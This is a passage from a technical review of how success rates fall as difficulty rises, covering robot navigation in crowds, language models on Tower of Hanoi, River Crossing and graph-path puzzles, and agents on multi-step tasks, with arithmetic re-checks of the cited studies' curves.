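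Later work reduced freezing. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) steered robots away from places where they were likely to freeze and reported over 80% less freezing in challenging scenarios. *DenseCAvoid* (Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues, 2020) added predictions of pedestrians' movements to a learned controller. In its tests, three or four simulated people appeared suddenly in front of the robot, and the paper counted how often the robot froze or got stuck turning back and forth.

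| Distance at which people appeared | Depth camera only | Camera and laser scanner | Both, with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 1.5 metres | 53% | 33% | 5% |
| 1.5 to 2 metres | 27% | 0% | 0% |

With predictions, freezing went from certain to rare over about half a metre. The researchers blame the robot's turning limit of 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) per second. Better predictions can't help if the robot has no room to turn. At its top speed of 1 metre per second, a robot with that limit can move sideways only about 20 centimetres in its first metre of travel, but about 44 centimetres in 1.5 metres.

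A robot's performance can drop sharply when a person comes within a certain distance, yet decline only gradually as the crowd gets denser. For example, a robot might always freeze when someone is within a metre. If people are scattered at random, the chance that at least one is that close is 27% at 0.1 people per square metre, 54% at 0.25 and 79% at 0.5, so the robot would freeze more and more often as density rose, without a sudden jump. Its maker would find the cliff only by testing the robot at different distances from a person.

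### From still obstacles to moving people

In several experiments, performance dropped more when obstacles started to move than when their number rose. *DWA-RL* (Patel, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) combined the dynamic window method with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It compared this combination with the ordinary dynamic window method and an earlier learned planner, in 50 simulated trials per scenario.

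| Scenario | DWA-RL | Earlier learned planner | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obstacles with sharp turns | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two pedestrians, sometimes hidden by walls | 100% | 76% | 90% |
| Four pedestrians crossing a corridor | 54% | 33% | 42% |
| 17 people, some standing still, in 13 by 8 metres | 40% | 31% | 30% |

DWA-RL lost 46 points between the static course and the corridor with four pedestrians, and only 14 more with 17 people. The first drop is far too large to be chance, but the second could be, since with 50 trials per scenario its margin of error is about 19 points either way.

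Movement alone can't explain the failures, because DWA-RL succeeded every time with two moving pedestrians. The corridor had more people, and they crossed the robot's route at angles of 45 or 90 degrees. A tester would have to vary the number of people and their direction separately to find out which caused the failures. Adding people doesn't always lead to more failures. The system in *DenseCAvoid* succeeded in 87% of simulated attempts with 10 people walking at random and in 100% with 15 people walking towards it in a narrow corridor.

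The 2025 BARN Challenge ran the same software on static and moving obstacles in simulation. The score of RobotiXX, a team from George Mason University, fell from 0.4873 with static obstacles to 0.1042 with moving ones. LiCS-KI, which used reinforcement learning, fell from 0.4611 to 0.1125. Xiao and colleagues note that most teams had not optimised their software for moving obstacles. The score also rewards speed, so it is unclear how much the success rate fell. If the organisers used the same formula for both tests, 0.1042 could mean 21% success by a fast robot or 83% by a very slow one. The organisers removed moving obstacles from the 2026 finals and plan to concentrate on static courses because few teams worked on moving obstacles.

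In physical tests, the learned controller in *SPIN* succeeded in 80% of runs among four static obstacles and in 60% when someone also put a moving obstacle in the robot's way. A conventional planner, working from a map made in advance, fell from 60% to zero in one room and from 40% to 20% in another. Uppal and colleagues explain that it could not cope with an obstacle that was not on its map. All the success rates are multiples of 20%, which suggests five runs per condition, so only the drop to zero is worth much attention. The learned controller had not been trained with moving obstacles either, but it coped better because it kept looking and revising its route.

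### Density in simulated crowds

*Characterizing the Complexity of Social Robot Navigation Scenarios* (Stratton, Hauser and Mavrogiannis, 2024) tested eight navigation methods in a simulated room 10 metres square, at seven evenly spaced crowd densities from 0.05 to 0.35 people per square metre. Each method faced the same 500 scenarios at every density. Success fell as density rose, with a correlation of −0.878. This was stronger than the correlation between success and room width, variety of walking directions or how cooperative people were.

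That number is a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the values, so it doesn't measure the shape of the curve. Suppose one robot's success rates at the seven densities are 98%, 95%, 92%, 89%, 86%, 83% and 80%, and another's are 98%, 97%, 96%, 95%, 20%, 19% and 18%. Both give a correlation of exactly −1, although only the second has a cliff.

Stratton and colleagues report that performance fell steeply at moderate to high crowd densities for three methods that predict people's paths and plan around them. They suggest that prediction errors do more harm as the number of people rises. Simpler methods often had equal or higher success rates, but most of them passed closer to people.

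There are few tests of learned navigation at densities well above those used in training, and the clearest one is part of this study. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a planner called RGL with 5 simulated people, then tested it at up to seven times that density. They had also tried training it with 10 and 15 people, but it did not learn to avoid collisions. RGL's success fell substantially as density rose, though it still beat the three prediction-based methods in nearly all the experiments.

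Stratton and colleagues interpret RGL's decline as a sign that it was operating outside its training conditions. But its success rate closely followed that of ORCA, a hand-written avoidance rule with no training data, so density itself may explain most of the decline. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare RGL with a version trained successfully in the denser crowds.

Some robots slow down in a crowd instead of failing. *Avoiding Dense and Dynamic Obstacles in Enclosed Spaces* (2021) simulated a robot moving against a stream of people in a corridor 6 metres wide. On average, the robot took more than twice as long to reach its goal with 100 people as with 2, because it often had to slow down or stop. When it moved with the stream, density made almost no difference. Slowing down is graceful degradation, but it can become failure when there is a time limit. In *Beyond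 Visibility Limits* (2025), a learned planner ran out of time on BARN courses because it steered around nearby obstacles without a planned route through the whole course.

The results of all these simulations depend on how the simulated people behave. In many of them, people walk as if the robot were invisible, which makes dense crowds too hard because nobody steps aside. In others, people give way too readily, which makes crowds too easy. Stratton and colleagues cite earlier work in which a "blind" robot that drove straight ahead outperformed advanced planners. In their own study, most of the simulated people did react to the robot, but the robot was given everyone's exact position. In a real crowd, people block the sensors' view of one another more as density rises.

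Most tests also stop at low densities. Stratton and colleagues tabulated 40 earlier evaluations, of which half used fewer than 0.1 people per square metre and only four went above 0.25. Their own simulations went up to 0.35, well below the 0.55 at which the reactive planner failed in the cafeteria.

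## Language models on puzzles and graphs of rising complexity

Testers have finer control over puzzles than over crowds because they can set the exact size of each puzzle, and a program can check every move of an answer. In June 2025, researchers at Apple used puzzles to argue that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, fail completely beyond a certain complexity. Other researchers disputed the cause over the following months.

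### The original experiment

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The model moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping.** A row holds $n$ red checkers, an empty space and $n$ blue checkers. The two colours have to swap sides, which takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
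- **River Crossing.** $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The model rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a target order, moving only the top block of a stack.

Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode and DeepSeek R1, with ordinary versions of the same models, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had to write out the full list of moves, and a single illegal move failed the attempt. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

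On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks.

The reasoning models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer near the point where accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this drop as a basic limit on how these models extend their reasoning to harder problems.

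In another test, the prompt included a step-by-step method for solving the puzzle. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping barely changed, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. Since the models no longer had to discover the method, the main obstacle was carrying it out.

The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi looks like a cliff partly because success is plotted against the number of disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move is constant, each disk roughly squares the success rate. A model that gets 0.5% of moves wrong would solve 86% of puzzles with 5 disks, 53% with 7, 8% with 9 and 0.6% with 10. Plotted against the number of moves, the same results would show a gradual decline as errors compound.

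Claude's error rate per move seems to have risen with the number of disks, though, which would make the fall steeper than compounding alone would. Claude solved nearly all the 5-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. With 10 disks, its first error came at around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate, it would have solved only 73% of the 5-disk puzzles. With 12 disks, it went wrong before move 50.

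The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. Claude could complete 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, making its first error as early as the fourth crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few River Crossing examples in training. Another possible explanation, from Lawsen, is that a simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas a puzzle like Blocks World requires choosing among many possible moves.

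### Objections and the reply

In a comment dated 10 June 2025, Lawsen argued that the models had cut long answers short and that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. As evidence for the first point, Lawsen cited a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model's answer to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle included the sentence "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

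Lawsen also objected to the Blocks World prompt, which asked for the shortest solution. A simple procedure can quickly find a solution close to the shortest, but finding the shortest becomes extremely hard as the number of blocks grows. The checking program accepted any valid solution, so a model that followed the instructions was attempting a harder problem than the one Shojaee and colleagues scored. The prompt in their revised paper no longer asks for the shortest solution.

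In that revision, Shojaee and colleagues also removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They argued that the main result still held because the models had also failed on much smaller puzzles. With 8 disks, for example, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, long before the model could have run out of space. This answers the objection about length well, because an illegal move is an error, not an abbreviation. The River Crossing failures at three pairs also remain valid, because the three-pair puzzle can be solved.

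Their reply to another criticism is weaker. Critics had suggested that the models failed because they choose each token partly at random, which gives a long answer many chances to go wrong. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek R1 at a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the token it rates most likely. R1 then collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9, so randomness had helped slightly. But the most likely token can also be wrong, so removing randomness doesn't remove errors.

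R1's results with randomness also fit a constant error rate. It solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles, which at that error rate implies about 3% with 9 disks. Twenty-five attempts are too few to reliably distinguish 3% from zero.

### Giving the model one piece at a time

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication from July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking for a few moves at a time would prevent the collapse, as it should if long answers cause it. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves, then started the next prompt from the position the model had reached. The shorter answers clearly did not solve the problem, because the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. However, they ran only 10 trials per size, and even 10 failures in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%.

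They also had two copies of the model take turns. The pair began to struggle at 4 disks. In most trials it made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without finishing.

The results for River Crossing were very different. The puzzle is solvable for up to three pairs with a two-person boat, up to five with a three-person boat, and any number with a boat for four or more. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also easily solved the puzzles with a two-person boat, although the models in the Apple study had failed at three pairs with that boat. It had the most trouble with a three-person boat when there were four pairs or, especially, five.

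The puzzle with 100 pairs is easy because the boat holds four, so partners never have to separate. Two pairs row across, one pair rows back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings. With a boat that holds three, partners have to separate, and for five pairs very few sequences of crossings work. A tester who measured difficulty by the number of pairs would have ranked the hardest puzzles among the easiest.

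In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025), Su, Marques and colleagues had the models make one move at a time through a software interface. The interface blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one, so the models didn't have to keep track of the disks. Even so, the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without a reasoning mode, collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once.

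A player can always recover from a wrong but legal move in the Tower of Hanoi, because every position can be reached from every other. The models failed by looping. With 8 disks, a model that returned to a position repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues suggest that writing the whole solution at once may be easier because the models can draw on complete solutions in their training data. They ran each test only once and stopped at 8 disks. They also did not try reasoning models with the interface, so the result may not hold for those models.

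One month later, another team solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model with no reasoning mode. Their system worked as follows:

1. A fresh prompt gives the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It contains nothing else from the history.
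2. The model returns the next move and the position that results.
3. The system discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The system repeats the same prompt until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then adopts it and goes on to the next move.

If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the answer that first gets $k$ votes ahead is right with probability

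$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The table applies this to a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong, roughly the error rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for short answers.

| Lead required | Chance of adopting a wrong move | Chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

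Voting works only if the errors are mostly independent. If the model makes the same wrong move every time, more votes won't correct it. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it was never wrong both times on the same step. In the full run, one step still needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long answers helped because the error rate rose to about 10% once an answer passed roughly 700 tokens.

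Before adding the votes, they measured several models' error rates on single moves and found that the rates stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. Adding disks therefore doesn't in itself make a move harder, at least when the model is given the strategy and the current position. Claude's rising error rate in the Apple study probably came from having to produce hundreds of moves in one answer while keeping track of the position.

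The sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi thus results largely from how people used the models. The error rate on a single move depends on the model and its prompt, but the number of disks at which the whole system fails depends on the setup around the model. Su and colleagues' interface also supplied the position before every move, and it made performance worse. However, their prompts included the full history of moves, and they used neither voting nor a supplied strategy. An experiment that removed these differences one at a time would show which mattered most. The move history is a plausible cause, because Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors in a chat lower later accuracy.

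Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only whether models can follow a plan. People supplied the strategy and defined the steps, which is harder to do for River Crossing with five pairs and a boat for three, where the right next move depends on the rest of the plan. If the model is more likely to pick a particular wrong move than the right one, voting makes failure more likely.

### Finding a path through a graph

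Performance can collapse even when the answer is short. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of one-way links between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another. A simple program can find such a path in time proportional to the size of the list.

They used two difficulty variables, the number of branches and the lookahead, which is how many steps ahead one must look to choose the next step. In a small example of theirs, the links are 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, and the task is to get from 5 to 6. The path can start with 3 or 4, so there are two branches. The lookahead is 2 because one must look two steps ahead to see that 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 1. In a chain with no branches, the lookahead is always 1, however long the chain is.

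On the hard part of NLGraph, an older benchmark of graph problems, the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini scored 96% and 99%, while the ordinary models DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o scored 79% and 75%. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated that the average lookahead in those problems was at most about 1.8, so the high scores don't show that the reasoning models had mastered the task. They built a new set, DeepRD, with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches, using 10 graphs for each combination.

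The reasoning models' accuracy fell sharply at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and earlier when there were more branches. The ordinary models failed at shorter lookaheads. OpenAI's larger reasoning model o3, which the researchers could afford to test only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, found 10% of the paths when there were two branches and none when there were more than two.

R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits, so running out of tokens cannot explain the collapse. As in the Apple study, the models used fewer tokens on the hardest problems.

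The models also failed on long chains, where they had no choices to make. But when the researchers listed the links of a chain in the order of travel, every model did almost perfectly. The models therefore seem to struggle with finding the right link in a long, shuffled list. The researchers read R1's reasoning in 20 cases where it had wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15 it had overlooked a link it needed, and in 5 it had missed one of the branches at the start. The rest of its reasoning was usually consistent but built on that first mistake.

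This may explain why accuracy fell so steeply. A graph with a lookahead of 100 has at least about 200 links with two branches and about 1,600 with 16. As the lookahead rises, the model has to look up more links, each in a longer list. If the error rate per lookup were also proportional to the lookahead, the 90-to-10 factor would be about 4.7. Ten graphs per setting are too few to show whether the real fall was sharper than that.

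Rameshkumar and colleagues then turned the same graphs into logic problems written with invented words, such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack". Although they asked only for the next step of the proof, the reasoning models' performance collapsed earlier, at a lookahead of around 16 to 32. Most of the real graphs they examined were within the range the models could handle, but many of the real proofs were not.

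The accuracy on these proofs did not fall to zero. It levelled off at about 50% with two branches and 25% with four, which is what random guessing would give. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy on hard problems, with answers of fewer than ten tokens on average, probably because it guessed more often. A tester can correct for guessing among $B$ branches by converting the accuracy $a$ into

$$\frac{a - 1/B}{1 - 1/B}$$

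With two branches, correcting for guessing lowers an accuracy of 75% to 50%, and an accuracy of 50% to zero. Without the correction, a tester could mistake a complete collapse for a partly working system.

### Newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Each puzzle had five or six difficulty levels, and a program checked every answer. The average success rate fell most between levels 3 and 4.

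The newer models generally failed at higher levels of complexity. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved most puzzles up to level 5 or 6, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between levels 1 and 3 on puzzles with many constraints or many steps. GPT-5 Pro solved satisfiability problems, the family that includes 3-SAT, up to level 6, whereas most other models failed from level 3.

But the order varied from puzzle to puzzle. At level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, only Google's Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse. DeepSeek V3.2 was also the only model to solve Rubik's Cube at level 6, although it broke down early on several other puzzles. On Sudoku, only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, had any success, and only at level 1.

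Utsho and colleagues describe these falls as similar to phase transitions, but their data can't establish that. They don't give the puzzle sizes behind each level or the number of attempts, so the step from level 3 to level 4 may have been much larger than the others. They also define the collapse point as the place where success falls fastest, which even a gently declining curve has.

They also argue that a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually, so abrupt failure indicates that a model relies on patterns from its training. Abrupt failure is weak evidence for this, because even a flawless program fails abruptly when it runs out of memory.

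Some of the cliffs in the original dispute have disappeared. The one at six pairs in River Crossing came from puzzles with no solution, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had overcome the one at three pairs by July 2025. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse near 8 disks disappears if a system gives the model a strategy, has it work one move at a time, and uses voting. It also disappears if the model may write a program instead of listing the moves. When models have to write out every move, some newer ones get further than others, but the puzzle sizes are unstated, so the difference in disks is unknown.

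As of late 2026, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer among the strongest models, so the critical points in these studies are out of date as estimates of what the best systems can do. The studies also can't show whether the best systems still have cliffs on larger versions of the same puzzles.

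## Tests that make an agent's environment harder step by step

Three studies from 2026 raised the difficulty of an agent's environment level by level and reported different performance curves. Song and Cai reported a cliff; Mittal reported a geometric decline, in which errors compound at a constant rate; and Naik, Xu and colleagues reported a steady slope in *Guardian Agent Bench*. The studies used different tasks, models and difficulty variables, so their curves can be compared only after some arithmetic.

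### More things to keep track of

Song and Cai built three simulated environments and varied two quantities in each. "State size" is the number of things the agent must track. "State dependency" is the number of conditions that must hold before an action is allowed. For example, putting a box away has two conditions if the agent must first unlock a cupboard and clear a shelf.

In the main environment, StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a set order. The researchers combined the four sizes, from 5 to 40, with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6. At every step, the model chose an action based on a written record of the world, then updated the record with the result. In most failed runs near the performance cliff, the record contained an error before the agent tried an invalid action, typically two steps earlier.

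Claude Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score at size 5 and scored zero at size 20. At size 10, its success depended on the number of conditions. In another environment, where each software tool needs the output of earlier ones, extra conditions already lowered success at size 5. The critical size therefore depends on how tightly the parts of a task are linked. A tester who measured it with one condition per action would set the limit too high for a task with six conditions per action.

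A fall from 100% to zero over a fourfold increase in size is much too steep for a constant error rate. At a constant rate, success would fall from 90% to 10% over about a 22-fold increase. An error rate that rises with load can also produce a fall this steep, though Song and Cai treat the fall as evidence against accumulating errors in general.

A finer scan put Haiku's critical point, the size at which its success rate crosses a threshold, at 14.04. This number doesn't measure how steeply success falls. With a threshold of 50%, a steady decline from 100% at size 9 to zero at size 19 would have almost the same critical point.

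Another possible cause is the limit of 40 steps per run. If larger puzzles need more moves, some may be unsolvable within it. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because the four models tested broke down at different puzzle sizes. But Song and Cai found that changing it had a significant effect, so the critical point depends on the whole setup, not just the model.

The choice of environment may have favoured a cliff. In a pilot, Song and Cai ran two models 10 times at each level of dependency. They kept an environment for the main test only if success moved in one direction and each model had a drop of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring levels. Only StatefulPuzzle passed. This was a weak filter, since 20 points is a difference of two runs out of 10. It also applied to dependency, whereas the main cliff appeared as size increased. The selection probably didn't create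 the cliff, but because of it, the StatefulPuzzle results can't show how common cliffs are.

Song and Cai write that stronger models break down later, which their own estimates don't support:

| Model | Critical size |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 |

GPT-4o broke down earlier than GPT-4o-mini, its smaller and cheaper version. The estimates have no margins of error, so some of the differences may be chance. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Song and Cai say they use "phase transition" loosely. They did not test whether the change gets sharper in larger systems, as it does in physics.

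### More steps to complete

Mittal analysed 10,664 runs by nine models with up to 671 billion parameters. Besides the hidden chain of links, the runs covered three tasks in which instructions arrive one after another: updating account balances, following one variable through a series of changes, and applying edits to a short text.

Mittal fitted a geometric curve, a straight line and a threshold to each of the 36 combinations of model and task, and picked the best fit with a statistical criterion that penalises complexity. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 cases. In the other eight, according to Mittal, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical number of steps.

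The geometric curve fit better than the two alternatives, but it may still fit poorly. None of the three curves can represent an error rate that grows with task length, and the hidden-chain results suggest that the rate did grow for several models.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
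| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

If the error rate per step is constant, the success rate on a task four times as long should be the original rate raised to the fourth power. Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 93% of the time at 4 steps, so it should have succeeded about 75% of the time at 16, but it never did. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate also fell more steeply between 8 and 16 steps than a constant error rate would predict. This geometric law may describe most of Mittal's data, but it fails on the task that most resembles an agent's work.

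Some of the numbers are unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B seems to improve between 4 and 16 steps, but only from one success to five, with about 15 runs per level, which could be chance. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models were near the maximum at 2 steps, but the published table shows seven. The money for model access ran out before the longest version of the task was complete.

Formatting errors may also explain part of the decline. In 21% of runs, the model gave at least one reply that the test program could not read as an action, and this happened more often in longer tasks. With a more tolerant program, the drop might have come at a higher number of steps.

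Mittal also projects success rates for the lengths of well-known benchmarks, using a mean per-step reliability of 0.61, and gets 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But that mean would give only about 2% at 8 steps ($0.61^8 \approx 0.02$). The projections may be averages of separate projections for each model and task, raised by a few nearly perfect combinations. Either way, they are a poor guide to how any particular agent would do.

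### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

In Mittal's long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard rate, but a constant rate could also produce a decline, because Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from an error, and a wrong account balance makes every later balance wrong. For example, an agent that has a constant 2% chance of a first error at each of 30 steps and never recovers will get about 90% of the first ten steps right and 60% of the last ten.

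Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem in their running-total test by counting a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the task went on. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of them almost perfectly for many turns, so the drop came from having to keep track of the total as well.

The researchers call the effect of earlier errors "self-conditioning". They attribute it to training, which teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, so a series of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely. Making models larger didn't help. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect even at turn 100, so the length of the chat had little effect on them. The same models got worse when the researchers inserted errors into the history.

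Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the chat was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because the models had been trained to reach correct answers as well as to continue text, and because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped some Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner, and the Qwen models made mistakes while rechecking.

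It is harder to tell how often self-conditioning occurs in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on general assistant questions, 33% on online shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks. The agent typically kept repeating an action that had already failed. An agent that can't find another approach would also repeat failed actions, so these percentages are rough.

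Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested the same models with and without their own earlier replies in the chat, using 48 arithmetic problems that the user revealed one piece at a time. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of the problems with its earlier replies and 90% without them. Mistral-7B solved 6% with them and 35% without. Llama-4 Scout also did worse with its replies, but the difference could be due to chance. Removing the replies also shortened the text, so errors in the replies may not explain the whole difference.

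### Step count or context length?

As an agent works, both the number of steps and the amount of text in its context grow. To separate their effects, Mittal ran the three instruction tasks in three versions. For each, the table shows how much the odds of success (successes per failure) fell when the number of steps doubled.

| Version | What the model received | Reduction in odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|
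| Normal | One instruction per turn, with the full history | 36% |
| Shortened | One instruction per turn, with recent history and a carried-over state | 50% |
| Single prompt | All the instructions at once | 33% |

The single-prompt version started from a lower success rate but declined about as fast as the normal one, so spreading the work over many turns did not cause the decline. Mittal concludes that the number of steps caused it and the length of the context did not. The result doesn't establish this, because a single prompt also gets longer with every added instruction.

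Shortening the context helped. When Sinha and colleagues let models see only the most recent turns of the running-total task, the models kept going for longer. In a second experiment, Şenol gave three models 100-turn tasks, such as tracking stock across warehouses, with a question at every turn. With the full history, accuracy averaged 8% to 11% over turns 21 to 100. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 65% to 71%.

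These results are compatible if the effect of shortening the context depends on whether it still holds a correct record of everything the agent needs. In the running-total task, the agent needs only the latest total, and Şenol's summary was always correct because a program computed it. Mittal's shortened version removed some of the agent's earlier working, which the agent may have needed. Şenol points out that the summary shortened the text, removed the model's wrong replies and spared the model from applying all the earlier updates, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helped.

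With full history, accuracy was about 61% over the first five turns and 25% to 31% over turns 6 to 20. Şenol describes this as a collapse within about twenty turns, but it was not a cliff. A model that had a constant 16% chance of losing track on each turn and never recovered would average 61% and then 14% over the same turns. The measured decline was gentler, perhaps because some questions didn't depend on the part of the record that had gone wrong.

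Keeping more text can also be essential. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b could compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. The model had to carry four large numbers from call to call, and one wrong digit would ruin the result. With one hosting provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint got it right. Another 71 runs produced none, though some of these were test runs that the researchers aborted. The success rate was therefore between 20% and 62%, or one fatal error in roughly 120 to 400 calls.

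When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, its success rate collapsed. Putting the same text in the visible part of the chat didn't help, and those runs usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. A developer could therefore create an early cliff by changing how the software passes text back to the model.

One recurring failure in this test was skipping exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64-round calculation. It happened in seven of the long runs and in no successful run. A constant error rate would not produce this pattern. If the fault depends only on position, a tester who lengthened the task round by round would see success drop once the task passed round 40.

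Models also differ greatly in how far they get on the same task. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a reasoning model could look up and add in one reply while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The collapse within 16 steps in Mittal's study is therefore not a general limit for language models, although following a hidden chain is a different task from adding numbers.

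### More turns in office tasks

Naik and colleagues tested agents on 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. They define a turn as a group of tool calls that can run at the same time. Listing a customer's orders from the past 30 days, for example, takes two turns, because an agent can look up the customer and today's date together but needs both results before it can request the orders.

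Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 82.3 on one-turn tasks to 51.2 on seven-turn tasks, an average of about 5 points per extra turn. If each turn were as likely to fail as a one-turn task, the seven-turn score would be about 26. One possible reason the score fell less is that some failures, such as a badly worded final answer, have little to do with the number of turns. The agent's most common failure was omitting a required tool call.

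This is the only one of the three studies in which performance declined gradually, and it is also the least controlled. The scenarios differ from level to level, so the seven-turn ones may be harder or easier for reasons other than length. Most scenarios have one to three turns, so few are long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both helped write the scenarios and scored the answers, though its scores matched human reviewers' in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Performance could also drop sharply beyond seven turns.

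The next table puts the three studies on the same scale. The expected values are calculated as if every item, step or turn had the same independent risk of failure. Where the starting rate was 100%, they also account for the number of runs that rate is based on.

| Agent | Increase in difficulty | Success at the start | Expected at the end | Measured at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 to 20 items | 100% | At least 86% | 0% |
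| GPT-4o-mini | 4 to 16 steps | 100% | At least 40% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 to 16 steps | 100% | At least 40% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 to 7 turns | 82% | 26% | 51% |

Haiku and GPT-4o-mini fell much faster than they would under a constant risk. Chance could explain the small gap between DeepSeek-V3's result and that prediction, and Opus 4.5 did better than predicted. Mittal's geometric law and Song and Cai's cliff therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because several of Mittal's own models also fell too steeply to fit the law.

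Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, looked for the point where performance collapses in four kinds of environment: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks into one, and plotted the results for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. They reported that success was stable or fell gently at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on web tasks, and later on operating-system and database tasks.

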